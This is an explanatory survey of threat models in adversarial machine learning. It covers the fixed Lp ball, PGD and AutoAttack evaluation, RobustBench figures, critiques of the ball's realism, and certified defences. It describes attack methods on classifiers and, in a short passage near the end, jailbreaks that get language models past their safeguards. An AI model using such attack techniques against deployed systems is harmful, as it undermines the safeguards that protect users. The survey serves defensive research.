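# Uncertain threat models in adversarial robustness: the limits of the fixed Lp ball

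## Threat models and the Lp ball

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well machine-learning models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail. The standard case is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Around 2013, two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, found that an attacker who can inspect such a model can compute a change to an input that makes the answer wrong. Szegedy's group did this with changes that a person would not notice. Most of the large literature on defences that followed assumes that an attacker can change an input only within a fixed distance, and calls a model robust if its answers stay the same under every change within that distance. Researchers disagree about whether attackers outside the laboratory face such a limit, and about what a defender should do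 when the limit is unknown.

### What the attacker may do

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad sense, in which any input counts if an attacker designed it to make the model err. Goodfellow gives an instance in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He looked for a scene that would confuse a vision model and photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, rather than altering an existing picture. The model returned the single tag "material". In the narrow sense, which most papers on defences use, an adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model that had classified it correctly now gets it wrong. Using the narrow sense means assuming that attackers start from a given input and cannot move far from it.

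A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A burglar at a door with face recognition wants the system to identify him as one particular employee (a targeted attack), whereas a vandal may be satisfied with any wrong label (an untargeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's internals completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect the attacks, train on them and usually win, so researchers studying defences mostly let the attacker move second and adapt to the finished model.

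A perturbation set defines what the attacker can do. It contains every changed input that the attacker may produce from a given input. In most papers, this set is an Lp ball. If an image is written as a list of numbers, the change to it is a list of differences, δ, and an Lp norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one number, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Researchers also refer to L0, which counts how many numbers changed and is not strictly a norm. The ball around an input contains everything within a chosen distance of it, called the radius and usually written ε (epsilon).

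### The robust objective and how researchers test it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the defender's problem in its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255\}$$

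Here f is the model, θ its adjustable parameters, x an image with label y drawn from the data distribution D, and L the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part finds the allowed change to each image that gives the highest loss. The outer part adjusts θ to minimize the average of these highest losses.

The formula makes two assumptions that are easy to miss. First, it keeps the label y for x + δ, which makes sense only if no change in S alters what the image shows. Second, it averages over x, so the attacker chooses the worst change but not the starting image, which is drawn from the data distribution. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker could search for one input that the model misclassifies and send it every time.

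Nobody has a closed formula for the inner maximum when f is a neural network, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss, and moves the number slightly in that direction. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) If a number is then more than 8/255 from its original value, the attack moves it back to the limit, which is the projection. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 each, enough to cross the ball from one face to the other. Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training images throughout learning and fits the model to the altered versions. With ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

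Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, because the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known. Researchers instead report accuracy under the attacks they tried, and a better attack can lower that figure. This happened often in the early years. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than claimed.

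Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to address this problem. It is a fixed set of four attacks, including modified versions of PGD, and has no settings for a defender to get wrong. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one. In eight cases the drop exceeded 30 percentage points.

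RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs in ten classes, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The organisers accept only models that AutoAttack can evaluate fairly. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a model must have usable gradients, be deterministic and run no optimisation during inference, because defences that break these rules often only hinder gradient attacks. The organisers also invite attacks tailored to particular models, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

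On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, an undefended model classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack. The 2018 model from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work made PGD training the standard defence, classifies 44.04% correctly under attack. The leading model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images after training on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Another model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the best RobustBench figure is 42.66%. The CIFAR-10 table has no entries dated after 2024, so it may lag behind the literature. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, published by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, reports 74.97% in the same setting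 from its own AutoAttack run, but the table does not include that model.

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that the model's prediction does not change anywhere in a stated perturbation set around an input. Khan and colleagues describe one such proof for a network that converts an image into a list of features, which a simple classifier then reads. If the network stretches distances near the image by at most a factor K, and the classifier's answer stays the same for every list of features within a distance ε of the original, then the prediction stays the same for every image within ε/K. For example, if K = 4 and ε = 2, the certified radius is 0.5. The hard part is establishing K. Khan and colleagues encouraged the network to respect this bound during training, by sampling noisy inputs and penalising violations, but did not prove that it does, so they present their results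 as empirical. The only model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with a stated proof has 32.24% provable accuracy and classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, though RobustBench concentrates on uncertified defences, so this should not be taken as the best certified result.

### Where the ball came from

An attacker may give a classifier any image, so ideally we would test it on any image. But scoring its answers requires correct labels, and having a person label every image that an attack produces is slow and expensive. A 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed taking an image with a known label and assuming that every image in a small Lp ball around it has the same label. An attack can then generate and score millions of images without human labeling.

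Looking back four years later, Goodfellow calls the result a toy game and says it models no real security scenario. He compares it to the fruit fly in biology, a convenient organism for basic research. This is his recollection, and he had by then become disappointed with how the game turned out, but it agrees with the labelling argument he credits to the 2014 paper. He also argues that the radius should be as large as possible without changing the image's class, because a larger ball covers more of the space of unlabelled images. He rejects the common idea that the changes should be small so that people cannot see them.

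The same purpose guided the choice of norm. Goodfellow illustrates it with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. He added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel of a picture of a 4. The result is still obviously a 4, but its L2 distance from the original is 4.8, while the data contain a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball large enough to contain the noisy 4 can therefore also contain digits of another class, and the assumption about labels fails. L-infinity avoids this problem here, because the noise has size 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. He grants that noise is a favourable example for L-infinity and that L0 and L1 do better in others, but his main aim was to discourage the use of L2. He also limits the argument to recognising objects in images. For malware, he says, the relevant changes are those that keep the program working.

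The Lp ball also became standard because it is convenient. An attack can project onto it in one line of code, by clipping each number for L-infinity or shrinking the whole change to the permitted length for L2. A fixed norm and radius also let anyone compare defences from different papers. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* page says it uses L-infinity and L2 because they were the most studied in the literature. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but it has nothing to do with attackers. As a result, one of the two standard norms is the one Goodfellow advised against.

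Goodfellow had hoped that the defences that did best in the toy game of resisting attacks within the Lp ball would also do well on images outside it for which nobody could measure performance. In 2018 he reported that the best defences were those trained to optimise the score directly, and that they did not generalise beyond the ball.

### Two balls around one small image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The two usual perturbation sets are the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, about 0.031, and the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Neither ball contains the other, because the L2 ball allows a single value to change by as much as 0.5, while changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

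The L-infinity ball lets an attacker change every one of the 3,072 numbers by up to 0.031. Changing them all by the full amount gives an L2 length of 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74, which is well over three times the L2 ball's limit of 0.5. Within that limit, the attacker could change only 254 of the numbers by the full 0.031, about 8% of the image, and would have to leave the rest unchanged.

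In an L2 ball of radius 0.5, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit, if he leaves the others unchanged. For instance, he could raise the red value of one pixel from zero to half brightness. If he changes every number in the image equally, each can move by only 0.009.

| What the attacker can do to a CIFAR-10 image | L-infinity ball, radius 8/255 | L2 ball, radius 0.5 |
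|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single number | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Largest equal change to all 3,072 numbers | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Greatest L2 length of a change | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| Greatest L1 size of a change | 96.4 | 27.7 |

So neither ball contains the other. A perfect defence against the first could still fail on a single bright dot, and a perfect defence against the second could fail on faint noise over the whole picture. One ball can be enlarged until it contains the other, but with an L-infinity radius of 0.5 the attacker can turn any image uniform grey, which makes its label meaningless. Choosing a norm therefore means making a substantive assumption about what an attacker will find easy.

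### Which norm, what radius, and whether distance matters at all

The Lp ball is still the usual setting. Wu and colleagues report results for the two balls above, with 86.06% in the L2 case. Khan and colleagues (2026) formally define an adversarial example in terms of the ball. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluation at a single radius in a selective choice of norms, but describes it as common among researchers.

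A defender may be uncertain about different parts of the threat model, including the norm. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model can resist faint changes spread over the whole input, which L2 and L-infinity capture, but be much weaker against changes concentrated on a few input values. They find that available benchmarks do not test for these concentrated changes.

The choice of radius can also change which model ranks higher. Scionis and colleagues plot each model's robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change, and the resulting curves can cross. When they moved the L2 radius away from RobustBench's reference value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models they compared moved by at least two places under L-infinity. They propose ranking models by how far the whole curve falls short of the best accuracy that any model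 achieves at each size. This removes the arbitrary reference radius, but summing over a range of sizes still weights them in some way, and a defender who expects mostly small changes might reasonably prefer a model other than the top-ranked one.

The two rationales for the ball also imply different radii. Khan and colleagues speak of imperceptible changes, which suggests setting the limit where people start to notice them. Goodfellow's labelling argument would allow larger changes, up to the point where the picture no longer shows the same thing. Whether 8/255 meets either criterion depends on human perception and can't be determined by testing models.

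The remaining doubt is whether distance from a starting input limits the attacker at all. Testing more norms and larger radii can at least partly address uncertainty about which norm and radius to use. It does not help against a spammer who composes an image from scratch, an example from Gilmer and colleagues. The spammer has no original to stay close to, so there is no δ to measure and no radius that describes what he can do.

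## The case that real attackers are not confined to an Lp ball

The example of the spammer who has no original to stay close to comes from a longer argument by Gilmer and colleagues about how work on Lp balls relates to security. They inferred that well over fifty defence papers assume an attacker who starts from a randomly drawn input and can change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. Many of these papers present the problem as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues think that anyone who does so should be able to name at least one real system whose attackers work under roughly these limits, and they looked for one.

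### Five kinds of attacker

One taxonomy sorts attackers into five "action spaces", mainly by whether they can choose the starting input and by what must still be true of the input they submit.

| Action space | Starting input | What the submitted input must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A random draw from the data | A person cannot tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving change | A random draw from the data | It still clearly shows the same thing, such as the same person |
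| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice, or none | It looks to a person like a genuine input |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | It carries a payload, such as an advertisement or working malicious code |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | Nothing |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. He still has to show the match, so his changes must be content-preserving. His viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use tricks like these, and the changes are large by any Lp norm.

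As an example of non-suspicious inputs, the paper describes a group of people banned from a site. Cameras compare every visitor with the banned faces, while guards who do not know those faces watch for anyone covering up. The group only needs to get one member inside, so it can send whoever is easiest to disguise and use any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues also consider audio that makes a voice assistant unlock a door without alarming the people in the room. They admit that this example requires that the device not confirm the command aloud and that someone be there to become suspicious.

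A troll who wants to get objectionable pictures onto a social media service is content-constrained. Any objectionable picture will do, so if the filter catches one, he tries another. A person posting intimate pictures of a former partner has less freedom because the pictures must still show that partner. Gilmer and colleagues count this as a content-preserving attack. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face is unconstrained. He has to build something physical to put in front of the camera, but it doesn't have to look plausible to anyone.

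"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling real case in which an attacker was limited to indistinguishable changes. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, for example through deniability or more time before anyone reacts. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input, so he may prefer invisible changes without being limited to them. This matters because indistinguishable changes are the kind that the Lp constraint fits best.

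The five researchers call their scenarios sketches and do not claim to know the systems in detail. They looked for an example in 2018 and did not find one, but they allow that a realistic case might still turn up. Their unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than the later surveys and field studies of what attackers do.

### Stop signs and malware

Gilmer and colleagues examined the common motivating examples in defence papers. For each, they considered whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation over an attack that needs no machine learning.

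The most common example is a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a particular junction has to make a physical change that works from different angles and in different light, but the change doesn't have to be small. He can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car, whereas no car can read a sign that has been knocked down. Even the best-known physical attack on stop signs, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, used conspicuous changes.

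Traffic signs blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing a sign, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this, so its designers need a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails. That system should also limit the damage from an altered sign. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a classifier that resists tiny changes but classifies ordinary signs less accurately.

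Their comparison of the stop sign attacks leaves out the advantage of late detection, which they recognise in general when they discuss indistinguishable changes. A fallen sign is obvious to every driver and to whoever maintains the road, while a subtle alteration could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. An attacker who wanted many crashes over a long period might think that worth the effort. Still, this only gives the attacker a reason to be discreet, and a few stickers that pass for graffiti would be discreet enough.

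The malware example fits the Lp rules even less well. The attacker wants a program that does its damage and gets past a statistical detector. His constraint is that the program must keep working, but at least two defence papers instead limit how many of the features extracted by the detector he may change, which is an L0 constraint. Malware authors have no reason to care about that number. They can rewrite the code in any way that preserves its function, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and attach a decryption routine that varies randomly between copies. They also have no reason to start from a randomly chosen piece of existing malware.

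The effort needed to evade detection would be a real limit on malware writers. A detector that relies on features that are hard to alter can be useful even though a determined attacker could evade it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical detectors knowing this, and use them against known malware from unsophisticated attackers or to route suspicious files to the right expert.

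Other examples fail for similar reasons. A driver trying to avoid speeding tickets could design a number plate that software misreads, but a person may review the photograph. Mud or reflective spray would make the plate unreadable to both. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount will be caught when a bank teller looks at the image.

### Two crude attacks on a strong defence

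Gilmer and colleagues then tested a defence built for the Lp ball against an attacker not confined to it. They used the model that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 93.2% accuracy under attack for their own variant of the same defence.

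Gilmer and colleagues' new attacker only had to keep the digit readable. They intended this as a simple stand-in for someone who posts intimate pictures, since the person in them must stay recognisable. They defined the foreground of an image as every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. Their attack could change all the other pixels by any amount, and the model's robust accuracy against it was 0%.

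An even simpler attack draws a line across the image at a random angle and tries another if the model still answers correctly. It took a median of 6 queries to cause an error. The attack uses no knowledge of the model's weights, architecture or training data.

Enlarging the ball would not help, because the altered images are so far from the originals in every Lp norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. The assumption that every image in the ball has the same label would then fail.

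The paper describes the first result as unsurprising. The result is also narrow, because the rule for finding the background works only for MNIST. The paper gives no matching figures for an undefended model, so the test does not show that the defence made anything worse. It does show that a model can be close to the best available inside the ball and offer no protection against an attacker who is free to change the background. Testing whether robustness carries over between less extreme kinds of change would take more than one small dataset.

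### Attacking without changing anything

The attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, because each one makes some errors on ordinary test data.

They illustrate it with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People on Twitter had posted pictures that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Finding these pictures apparently took no knowledge of machine learning. A search for such posts finds only the successes, so it cannot show how often people failed. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's commentary on the paper, concludes that the first threat to plan for is a crowd of internet trolls trying silly things.

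If a model misclassifies a share r of ordinary inputs, an attacker who draws them at random needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. A defence that raises r therefore reduces the average number of tries. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences raised r, and conclude that by this measure the defended models were easier to attack than undefended ones.

On CIFAR-10, the difference between undefended and leading defended models has become small. The undefended model on RobustBench's table misclassifies 5.22% of clean images, so an attacker submitting clean images needs about 19 tries on average to find an error. The leading defended model misclassifies 6.32%, which reduces the average to about 16 tries. The model with a proof of robustness misclassifies more than half of clean images, so the attacker needs fewer than two tries on average.

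After finding one mistake, he can repeat it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works through the case of an attacker who may send m inputs and resends the first one that fails. The model's error rate under attack is then about

$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

If the ordinary error rate is 2% and there are 10,000 inputs, the attacker uses 50 tries on the search and succeeds on nearly every input after that, so the total error rate is about 99.5%.

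This calculation assumes an attacker who accepts any mistake. If he needs one particular wrong label, Goodfellow suggests dividing r by the number of classes as a rough guide, which raises the 50 tries to about 500 with ten classes. The attack hardly works for speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence.

It also requires that failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who wears glasses patterned to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance with someone trying to get a faked picture past a detector. The intruder risks arrest each time he fails. The faker can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. He can also use almost any picture that damages his target, while the intruder has to use his own face.

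The usual way of scoring defences makes some sense for the intruder. He can't choose his starting point, so it is useful to know the share of people whom the right glasses would get past the system, and a low share would deter him. But much of that deterrence disappears if he can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. In either case, the relevant perturbation set is the set of glasses he could wear, which is not an Lp ball.

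### Goodfellow's dissent

In a separate subsection of the 2018 paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his four co-authors about test error. They argue that a model that makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack, and that researchers should treat any loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, whether the attacker can reuse it, and whether many models share it.

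He supports this with the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that takes a single PGD step from the original image and changes every pixel value by the full ε. The set of images this attack can produce has zero volume, so a random point in the space of images has zero probability of landing in it. Yet anyone can compute these images, and an undefended model misclassifies nearly all of them. A model could therefore be wrong on a tiny part of its input space and still fail whenever someone attacks it.

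In the 2019 paper he uses the test set attack to challenge his co-authors' advice to reduce ordinary error. To keep the error rate under attack at 5% over 10,000 inputs, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. He suspects that in many tasks more than 1 in 10,000 inputs are ambiguous, in which case no fixed model could reach that rate. Over a longer deployment, even that rate would be too high.

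He concludes that the model has to keep changing after deployment. As a deliberately simple demonstration, he describes a classifier that stores every input it has seen and gives no answer when one is repeated. This defeats an attacker who resends a single misclassified input, which a fixed model can't do unless it makes no errors. He acknowledges that two people may legitimately receive the same email, that an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and that an attacker who has the model can collect thousands of different misclassified inputs in advance.

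Goodfellow seems to be right when attackers can try as often as they like, since the faker hardly cares whether his search takes 16 uploads or 19. When attempts are limited, the error rate matters more, and his co-authors' advice is sound for cases where an intruder may get only one attempt. Neither side sees this as a reason to return to the Lp ball. In his 2019 paper, Goodfellow says that adversarial training and certified defences do not help against an attacker who repeats a known mistake, though he still values them for handling changes in the kind of data a model receives.

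### When a defence is worth its cost

If a defence raises accuracy under attack but lowers ordinary accuracy, a defender has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it. Goodfellow thinks it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never present or always present. He points to a plot, from a version of his paper with Kannan and colleagues, in which the choice depends on how often an attacker is present.

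Suppose a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker. A model's overall accuracy is then its clean accuracy weighted by 1 − p, plus its accuracy under attack weighted by p. If a defence costs c percentage points on clean inputs and gains g points under attack, it breaks even when

$$p\,g=(1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The plot compares three models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One has no defence. Another uses adversarial training on a mixture of clean and altered images. The third adds adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which also penalises the model when its raw scores for an image and its altered version differ. ALP is a better choice than no defence only if the assumed attacker is present at least 7.1% of the time. The model with plain adversarial training is more accurate than ALP on clean images and more robust than the undefended model,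 but one of the other two always does better overall, however often the attacker is present.

Kannan and colleagues report 27.9% accuracy under attack for ALP and 0.7% for the undefended model, so g is about 27 points. A break-even point of 7.1% then corresponds to a loss of only about 2 points on clean images.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ALP model that its developers had released. The original evaluation had used at most 10 steps of PGD. With up to 1,000 steps and the same L-infinity limit of 16/255, the model's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 0.6%. The undefended model's accuracy was also roughly zero. The defence therefore gives no gain under attack, so g is zero and the defence is not worth using at any value of p.

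The developers accepted the result for the released model, but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The break-even point depends heavily on ALP's true accuracy under attack. If it were 5%, with the other numbers unchanged, the attacker would have to be present about a third of the time.

The method of comparison is still valid even though the example fails, but it requires more knowledge than a defender usually has. The defender has to estimate p, which may depend on the defence, since attackers will send more inputs to a system they can beat. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, while Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one advertisement through. Most importantly, the 7.1% covers only attackers who stay within the L-infinity ball, and excludes those who use other inputs,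 such as a dachshund in a costume.

### What a perfect measure of perception would change

Some of this argument is about Lp norms in particular. Gilmer and colleagues point out that these norms are poor proxies for what people see, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any Lp norm. If someone produced a measure that exactly matched human judgements of similarity, a defender could replace the Lp ball with a ball of images that people cannot tell apart.

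Most of the argument would still stand, as the paper states. The new ball would describe an attacker who needs his changes to be invisible, and the paper reports finding none. The line across the digit and the bag over the stop sign would both lie far outside the ball, because anyone can see them. For malware, human perception plays no part.

The test set attack would also still work, for a different reason. An unaltered image is at distance zero from itself under any measure, so it lies inside every ball. Robust accuracy counts it as a failure if the model misclassifies it, but the score would still be an average over starting images, and an attacker who picks his own image needs only one failure.

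A good measure would help most with content-preserving attackers, if it measured whether the content survives rather than how different the image looks. The boxing pirate starts from an original video, and whether viewers can still follow the match is a factual question. Gilmer and colleagues want such measures, but note that some of the best available ones rely on neural networks, whose own robustness is in doubt. In the three remaining action spaces, the attacker need not start from any particular input, so there may be no original to measure distance from.

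Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their objection an early study of spam filtering that limits how many features the spammer may change, because the study gave a realistic justification for the limit. They are therefore not objecting to all uses of norms.

Robustness can be tested without any distance limit, but the testing is slow. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model must say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and may decline to answer. Attackers get full access to the model and can submit any image they like. To stop a model from declining everything, the organisers require it to answer correctly on 80% of a set of clean pictures. A single confident mistake then defeats it, and the main prize goes to the first model that lasts 90 days. Several people must check every submitted image and agree that it is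 unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, a step that an Lp ball avoids, so the organisers limit each team to ten attacks a day.

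## The case for keeping the Lp ball

Researchers who want to keep the Lp ball mostly accept that it does not describe real attackers. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call it too weak a threat model, because real attackers need not stay inside it, and also too strong, because it lets an attacker set every number in the input as he likes, which requires complete control over what the model receives. They also admit that the practical effect of this research is unclear, since companies deploy models that small changes can fool and rarely use certified defences. Their reasons for keeping the ball do not depend on real attackers staying inside it.

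### A minimal requirement

The main argument for keeping the Lp ball is that a model in a security-critical job should at least withstand small changes to its input. If an attacker can make every change in some small ball, as well as other kinds of change, then a model that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker, though a model that passes may still fail elsewhere. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the same argument a little more cautiously in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, writing that a lack of Lp robustness "almost certainly" means a lack of robustness under more realistic threat models.

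This inference holds only if the attacker can make every change in the ball. An intruder wearing patterned glasses can't choose each pixel value that the camera records, and a malware author may find that no working program produces a particular small change in the detector's features. These attackers may have no way to exploit a given failure inside the ball.

Mangal and colleagues make a second argument, which doesn't depend on there being an attacker. They imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, and they say that such a model lacks conceptual soundness. Tennis balls often appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. If a change that means nothing to a person flips the model's answer, the model has a similar fault, because it must be relying on something unrelated to what the picture shows.

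Carlini and colleagues add a practical reason to look for worst cases. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attack that searches for failures may find it. If a capable attacker can't make the system fail, that is strong evidence that random situations won't either.

### Extending the ball to other changes

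Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, so the set of rotated copies is not an Lp ball in pixel space. But a rotation has only one parameter, the angle. A researcher can write the rotated image as T(x, θ), where x is the original image and θ is the angle, and require θ to stay between −10 and 10 degrees, which is a one-dimensional ball. If the attacker may also shift the picture, two more parameters describe the shift. Mangal and colleagues point to work of this kind as evidence that Lp methods are a foundation for studying other perturbation sets.

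Someone still has to write down the transformation first. That is easy for a rotation, but nobody has a short list of parameters for putting an apple in a mesh bag or dressing a dachshund as a hot dog. The mathematics carries over, but only experiments can show whether a model trained on small pixel changes also resists rotations.

Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can certify robustness to every change that preserves an image's meaning. A certificate needs an exact statement of which images count as similar, and they argue that no such statement exists for images in general. A certificate that relied on a second neural network to measure similarity would not guarantee robustness, because an attacker might fool both networks at once. There is also a proof that finding a distance that matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

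This is a good argument against waiting for a perfect measure of similarity, but a weaker one for the Lp ball in particular, because researchers can specify at least some other sets exactly, as the rotation example shows.

### A precise problem that nobody has solved

In a 2019 post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Catherine Olsson distinguishes studying adversarial examples as an unsolved research problem from studying them as a real-world threat. She says machine-learning experts usually know the difference, but that people in the media and in policy often miss it.

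The Lp ball is a realistic threat model only if it describes a real attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find one. It can still be a good research problem if it is precise and hard, and if solving it would teach us something. Goodfellow defends it on these grounds, as a clear and difficult game suited to basic research. Carlini takes a similar view in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that nobody is going to attack a system by making it mistake cats for guacamole, but that being able to do so points to something fundamental about how these models behave.

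Research on large language models shows the value of a precise threat model because it lacks one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare these models with image classifiers in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, so researchers needed a rule that kept the content roughly fixed, and they used the Lp ball. With a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, the developer wants no harmful output whatever the input was. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to a starting text, so there is no obvious ball to use. Researchers also have to decide whether an output is harmful, and often leave this to another language model, which may judge badly or be open to attack itself. Rando and colleagues conclude that it has become much harder to tell whether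 a defence is an improvement.

Work on the Lp ball eventually produced reliable comparisons of defences. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers broke over 50 defences published at leading venues with attacks adapted to each one. The field responded with public leaderboards such as RobustBench.

But a well-defined problem can attract more work than it deserves. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that researchers like small perturbations partly because they are easy to study. One short equation defines the problem, and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about spam or malware. Rando and colleagues themselves describe robustness in the ball as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They take this as a warning about the harder problems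 that have replaced it, but it could also be a reason to stop working on the ball. The basic-research argument justifies some of this work, but we can't use it to decide how much, and it doesn't support papers that present the ball as a security threat.

### Judging a defence by what it claims

Carlini and colleagues insist that every defence state its threat model, even when its purpose has nothing to do with security. Without one, critics either can't refute a claim of robustness or can refute it trivially, for instance by replacing the picture with a different one.

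If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, a critic's attack has to stay within that limit to count as a break. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker who instead uses L-infinity changes of less than 0.1. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, such a change can have an L2 length of almost 2.8, well outside the L2 ball. They consider a successful attack of this kind important because it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but it does not refute the claim.

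Only some of the attacks on published defences were breaks in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues broke the released model for adversarial logit pairing, because their attack stayed within its own L-infinity limit. Gilmer and colleagues did not break the defence from Madry's group when they drew lines across digits, because the lines lay outside the ball it was built for.

The rule determines whether a claim is true, but not whether it is worth making. When a customer's spam filter fails, the company can't answer by saying that the spammer broke the rules.

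### What a certificate proves

An attack can only show that a model is weak, and if it fails, a better attack may succeed later. A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same for every input in the ball, so no attack restricted to the ball can change it, including attacks not yet invented.

Mangal and colleagues favour certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model can stretch distances, like the factor K in the proof from Khan and colleagues. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius for L2 changes as the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1 and the gap is 0.7, the radius is about 0.5. Computing the radius takes a single run of the model, but the designer has to build the network so that its constant is known and small.

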